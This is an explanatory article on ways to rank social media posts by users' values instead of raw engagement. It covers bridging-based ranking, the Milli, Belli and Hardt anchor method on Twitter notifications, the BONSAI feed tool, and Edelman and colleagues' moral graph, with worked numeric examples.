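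One explanation is that Facebook's ranking, unlike X's, was already good at holding people's attention, so changing it could only reduce time spent. If so, X could have shown people fewer insults and increased the time they spent on it. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so some of the extra time on X may have replaced time on the phone.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on polarization if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new incentives. The history of Facebook's points suggests they would. Some might write more constructively, while others might learn only to use words the software rates as compassionate.

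### Approval from people who usually disagree

The fourth method in the table tries to avoid deciding which political values are best. It ranks a post by whether people who usually disagree would all approve of it. In the experiment, a language model estimated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. The post's score was the lower of the two estimates, and only posts that scored at least 3 qualified.

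Suppose 70% of a platform's users are Democrats.

| Invented post | Democrats | Republicans | Average over all users | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Attack on a Democratic senator | 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Report on a flood-relief bill | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |

Ranking by the average puts the attack on the Republican first. Ranking by the lower of the two parties' scores puts the flood report first, and it is the only post to qualify. Under this rule, a writer gains nothing by pleasing the more favorable side even more, and the larger party can't outvote the smaller one. But a well-documented report of a senator's corruption might also get a 5 and a 1, so the rule can rank an unwelcome truth as low as an insult. Someone must also decide which groups count, because a rule based on party doesn't protect against posts that divide the old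 from the young.

Some evidence supports the idea. In 2020 an internal Facebook study found that comments that drew engagement from politically diverse users tended to be much higher in quality than those that appealed to one side. Twitter adopted a similar principle for Community Notes, in which users add corrections to misleading posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the notes this principle favoured scored better on both helpfulness and correcting false information.

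In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, however, the method had no significant effect on polarization and cut time on X by about half a minute a day. This was a weak test of cross-group approval, because it used a language model's guesses about what Democrats and Republicans would approve of instead of their actual approval. The researchers did not systematically check these guesses, which may have been wrong.

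### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Two years before the Twitter audit, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way to measure value from all of a person's behaviour without choosing a weight for each action. They treat value as a hidden variable that influences what people do. They then use one action whose meaning they trust, called the anchor, to work out what the other actions mean.

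They applied this to Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. Users could click "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that users never click this on a notification they value. They also assumed that half of all notifications have value.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 notifications are worthless, and people click "See less often" on 10 of those and none of the others. The click rate for worthless notifications is then 2%. Suppose also that the rate is only 0.1% among notifications that lead to a retweet. If people still click "See less often" on 2% of the worthless ones, then 0.1/2, or 5%, of the retweeted notifications are worthless and 95% are valuable.

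The same calculation can give an impossible result. If people click "See less often" on 2.1% of the notifications they open, dividing by 2% implies that 105% of those notifications are worthless. The mistake is to assume that opening a notification doesn't affect whether people click the button, when they often open one to find out whether it is any good. If people click the button on 6% of the worthless notifications they open, then 35% of all opened notifications are worthless and 65% are valuable.

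The researchers' simplest model failed in this way and gave almost every action a zero probability of value. Their final model allows for the effect of opening a notification. To estimate that effect, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They made the crude assumption that none of the random notifications had value and that half of the chosen ones did.

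| Action | Probability that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicking on it in the app | 65% |
| Watching a video | 77% |
| Following a link | 84% |
| Replying | 93% |
| Retweeting | about 95% |

The order looks sensible, and the method can learn combinations that a weighted sum misses. For example, a long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the person there, and weaker evidence if they were already using it. But the researchers judged their models partly by whether the results looked reasonable, so a sensible order is limited support for the final model. They did not test a feed or a set of notifications ranked this way.

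The figure for replies is hard to accept because later research on X found that people often reply to argue with posts that go against their values. Someone who is arguing may not click "See less often", and the model then counts the reply as a sign of value. An anchor can correct for the other signals only if people use it on everything they don't value, and anger or compulsion might stop them. Milli and colleagues suggest comparing the results with surveys.

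### Values with their reasons attached

Buttons and ratings don't let people explain what they want. In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets people on the social network Bluesky describe a feed in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include, then scores posts against those rules. Users can edit the list and decide how much relevance, recency and popularity count.

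Fifteen volunteers tried it over several weeks. They found new posts and filtered out irrelevant or toxic ones, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Their experience is weak evidence of how well it would work for the many people who never open the settings page.

Written instructions are also ambiguous. A request for "more connection" could mean more posts from friends, more replies to one's own posts, or fewer arguments with strangers. Edelman and colleagues argue that plain text gives a system no reliable way to choose between these meanings, and that a ranking of preferences leaves out why a person holds them. They want systems to record values in a structured form, along with the reasons behind them, how they relate to one another, and the social setting that gives them meaning. A system could then represent that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible.

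Their most developed example is a "moral graph", which some of the same researchers had already built from interviews about how ChatGPT should answer difficult personal questions. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants first gave opposing answers, and some quoted the Bible. A language model then asked them what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, and some settled on whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and the researchers combined those judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

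A feed might use this kind of information to choose between two posts with the same predicted engagement. Suppose a woman explains that she wants to hear from friends so that she can support them when they need it. If the feed had recorded that reason, it could rank a friend's post about a bereavement above another friend's joke, even if she had never replied to a post about a bereavement.

Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their moral graph dealt with a chatbot's advice, and they report no test on a social media feed. Interviews also take users much more time than a one-tap survey. A platform would probably interview a few people and predict the values of everyone else, which would bring back the problem of weak predictions.

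Edelman and colleagues also propose an intermediary that would bargain with companies on behalf of thousands of users and pay each company according to how much it improved those users' lives, judged by the users' own values. A social app paid this way would lose money on an hour its users regretted. But it would also have an incentive to manipulate the intermediary's measure of improvement, and Edelman and colleagues list designing a measure that resists manipulation as an unsolved problem.
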